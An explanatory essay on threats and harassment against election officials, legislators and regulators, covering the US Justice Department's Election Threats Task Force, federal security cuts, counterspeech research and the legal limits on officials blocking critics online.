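The US Department of Justice launched its Election Threats Task Force in June 2021 to investigate and prosecute threats against election workers. By 2024 it had received more than 2,000 reports, opened more than 100 investigations and prosecuted 21 cases, according to Raw Story's *Risks of violent election threats skyrocket as Trump DOJ 'dismantles' protections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian investigation. Frightening or abusive messages are often legal and some senders are impossible to identify, so the low rate of prosecution, roughly one for every 100 reports,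 is not necessarily a failure.

The Department of Justice's archived *Election Threats* page lists 20 cases and mentions one more defendant, whom a jury acquitted. By late October 2024, courts had sentenced defendants in 12 of the 20 cases. Ten received prison terms of 30 days to three and a half years, one received home detention and one received probation. At least five of the 20 cases involved candidates or parties rather than the people who run elections. The department warned that it might treat the use of AI in an election crime as an aggravating factor, but none of its case summaries mentions AI.

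The task force now appears to be inactive, although the department does not seem to have formally abolished it. Senators asked about its future in March 2025 (Route Fifty, *Democrats push Justice Department to keep Election Threats Task Force amid rollbacks*, 2025). By June 2026 the department had gutted the Public Integrity Section, which had led the task force (Pagliery, *Justice Department appears to be quietly scrapping 'command center'*, 2026). Nikki Fisher, a former election security chief in Oregon, told the Guardian that the task force "appears to be defunct in practice" and that no new cases had followed. When the newspaper asked about the task force's status, the department sent nine press releases about foreign nationals charged with election fraud and identity theft. Federal prosecutors have continued to pursue threats against other officials, including Troy Lamont Rishell's voicemails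 to a congressman.

Nobody has shown that the prosecutions deterred anyone. Punishment usually deters people only if they believe it is likely and will come soon, but one woman who threatened a Michigan official after the 2020 election was not sentenced until January 2024. Good Morning America reported that senators from the president's party were pressing the department to do more before the 2024 election.

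Prosecution can also stop the person who is caught from continuing, which helps more when a few people are responsible for most of the abuse. Stopping the most prolific abuser in the study of Finnish ministers would have removed less than 1 per cent of the abusive tweets, but Alan Filion alone made hundreds of swatting calls. An investigator with limited time may prevent more harm by finding one such caller than by pursuing a hundred people who each sent one abusive message.

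### Federal cuts and the fall in reported abuse

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, used to send advisers to check election offices for weak locks, exposed entrances and similar problems. It carried out more than 1,300 physical security assessments for local election offices in 2023 and 2024, according to the *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (2026). ProPublica reported that the Trump administration then froze this work and fired or transferred all of the agency's election specialists. A department spokesperson said CISA had strayed from its legal mission into "electioneering".

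The Justice Department has also closed a central election command post and restricted state officials' access to threat briefings, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Cutting Back on State Election Safeguards* (2026).

In the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, 75 per cent of local election officials said their state or local government had provided no additional resources to address the federal cuts. Only 6 per cent said the state and local response had fully replaced what was lost, according to Norden. A group of election and police leaders provides some help by training local offices, as do former CISA staff who now publish security advice. But a county cannot easily trace a bomb threat to another country, and more than 200 such threats, apparently from abroad, targeted polling places on and after election day in 2024.

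Restoring the money might not be enough to bring the service back, because many officials no longer trust the federal government. Parks (2026), in *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections*, reports that some worry the Department of Homeland Security will try to undermine results Trump dislikes. Officials with that fear are unlikely to show the department their security weaknesses.

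The timing makes it hard to attribute the recent fall in reported abuse to protective measures. The share of election officials reporting abuse rose between 2023 and 2025, and for much of that period the task force was winning convictions and CISA was inspecting offices. The share fell only after both efforts had largely stopped. This does not show that protection causes abuse, since a presidential election may have driven the rise and turnover among officials may explain much of the fall. Local police work may also have reduced abuse, but the survey did not compare officials who had it with officials who did not.

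A state that could not assess every office at once could run a fair test. If 1,300 offices applied, it could choose 650 by lot for the first year and compare threats, break-ins and resignations in the two groups. If about 32 per cent of the officials still waiting reported abuse over the year, a difference of seven percentage points would probably be detectable. Choosing by lot matters because the offices that seek help first are often those already receiving threats.

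### Filters, reporting and counterspeech

Online tools can reduce the abuse an official sees without reducing the amount people send. A filter that hides comments containing certain words may spare a legislator some distress, but it can also hide a threat that the police should see. It may miss an abusive image with no text, or hide a constituent's message that quotes an insult to complain about it.

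Midthun and Spear recommend that a trusted staff member monitor a mayor's social media to protect the mayor's mental health. A person can recognise a serious threat in language that a filter would miss. However, this moves the distress to someone who is usually paid less and never ran for office. A small-town mayor may also have no staff.

Some reporting channels work much better than others. In the University of Michigan experiment, X removed fake nudes after copyright claims but not after reports of nonconsensual nudity, so the choice of reporting form can matter more than how harmful the image is. The images showed invented people, so the experiment did not test whether X handles reports from officials better.

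Counterspeech means replying to abusive people in the hope of changing their behaviour. *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech in a social media field experiment* (Hangartner and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic messages. The researchers randomly assigned users to receive a reply appealing to empathy, a humorous reply, a warning about consequences or no reply. Over the next four weeks, the empathy group posted 0.1 standard deviations less xenophobic material and deleted 0.2 standard deviations more of their old posts. Humour and warnings had no consistent effect.

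These effects are small, and the experiment did not study abuse of officials. Someone who posts a slur in passing may be easier to embarrass than someone who believes a regulator is destroying free speech. A reply from the official could also give a harasser the attention they wanted, so an experiment on abuse of officials should test replies from other people.

An official may not be free to block abusive accounts. In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that blocking can count as government action if the official had authority to speak for the government and was using it in the posts concerned. A blocked critic may then have a free-speech claim. Blocking also shuts someone out of every post on a page, including official announcements. Muting is safer because the person can still read and comment, but the official no longer sees their messages.

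### Local officials and regulators

The Princeton researchers who survey local officeholders have also interviewed more than 275 of them. Their Bridging Divides Initiative groups what officials ask for into five kinds of help:

- training and preparation;
- security that is easier to obtain;
- clear rules on when and how to respond to threats and harassment;
- support from colleagues and institutions, so that officials feel less alone;
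- longer-term efforts to change political norms.

Only one of the five is mainly about equipment. Clear rules could be among the easiest to provide, since a council can decide in one meeting who calls the police and when a chair may suspend a hearing. But the rules must also protect angry residents who are merely rude. For officials who do need equipment, Midthun and Spear point to a nonprofit that offers alarms and services for removing personal data from the internet, free or at a large discount. This helps with unequal access, but only if officials know the nonprofit exists.

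Regulators can fall outside all these arrangements because they have no campaign funds and schemes for legislators do not cover them. According to Bannister, Julie Inman Grant told an audience in 2026 that regulators like her do not receive the protection available to elected members of parliament. Her argument is strong because people doxxed her family over her official decisions, as they might have done to a minister.

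A government could offer the same threat assessment to legislators, election officials and regulators, then pay for protection according to the danger each person faces. This would cost little in a year with few threats, and a regulator in a dispute with a powerful company would not have to wait for a new law before getting help. Giving every regulator a guard would be wasteful, since most are little known to the public. Inman Grant called her situation "kind of a new case", because Elon Musk has singled out few regulators.
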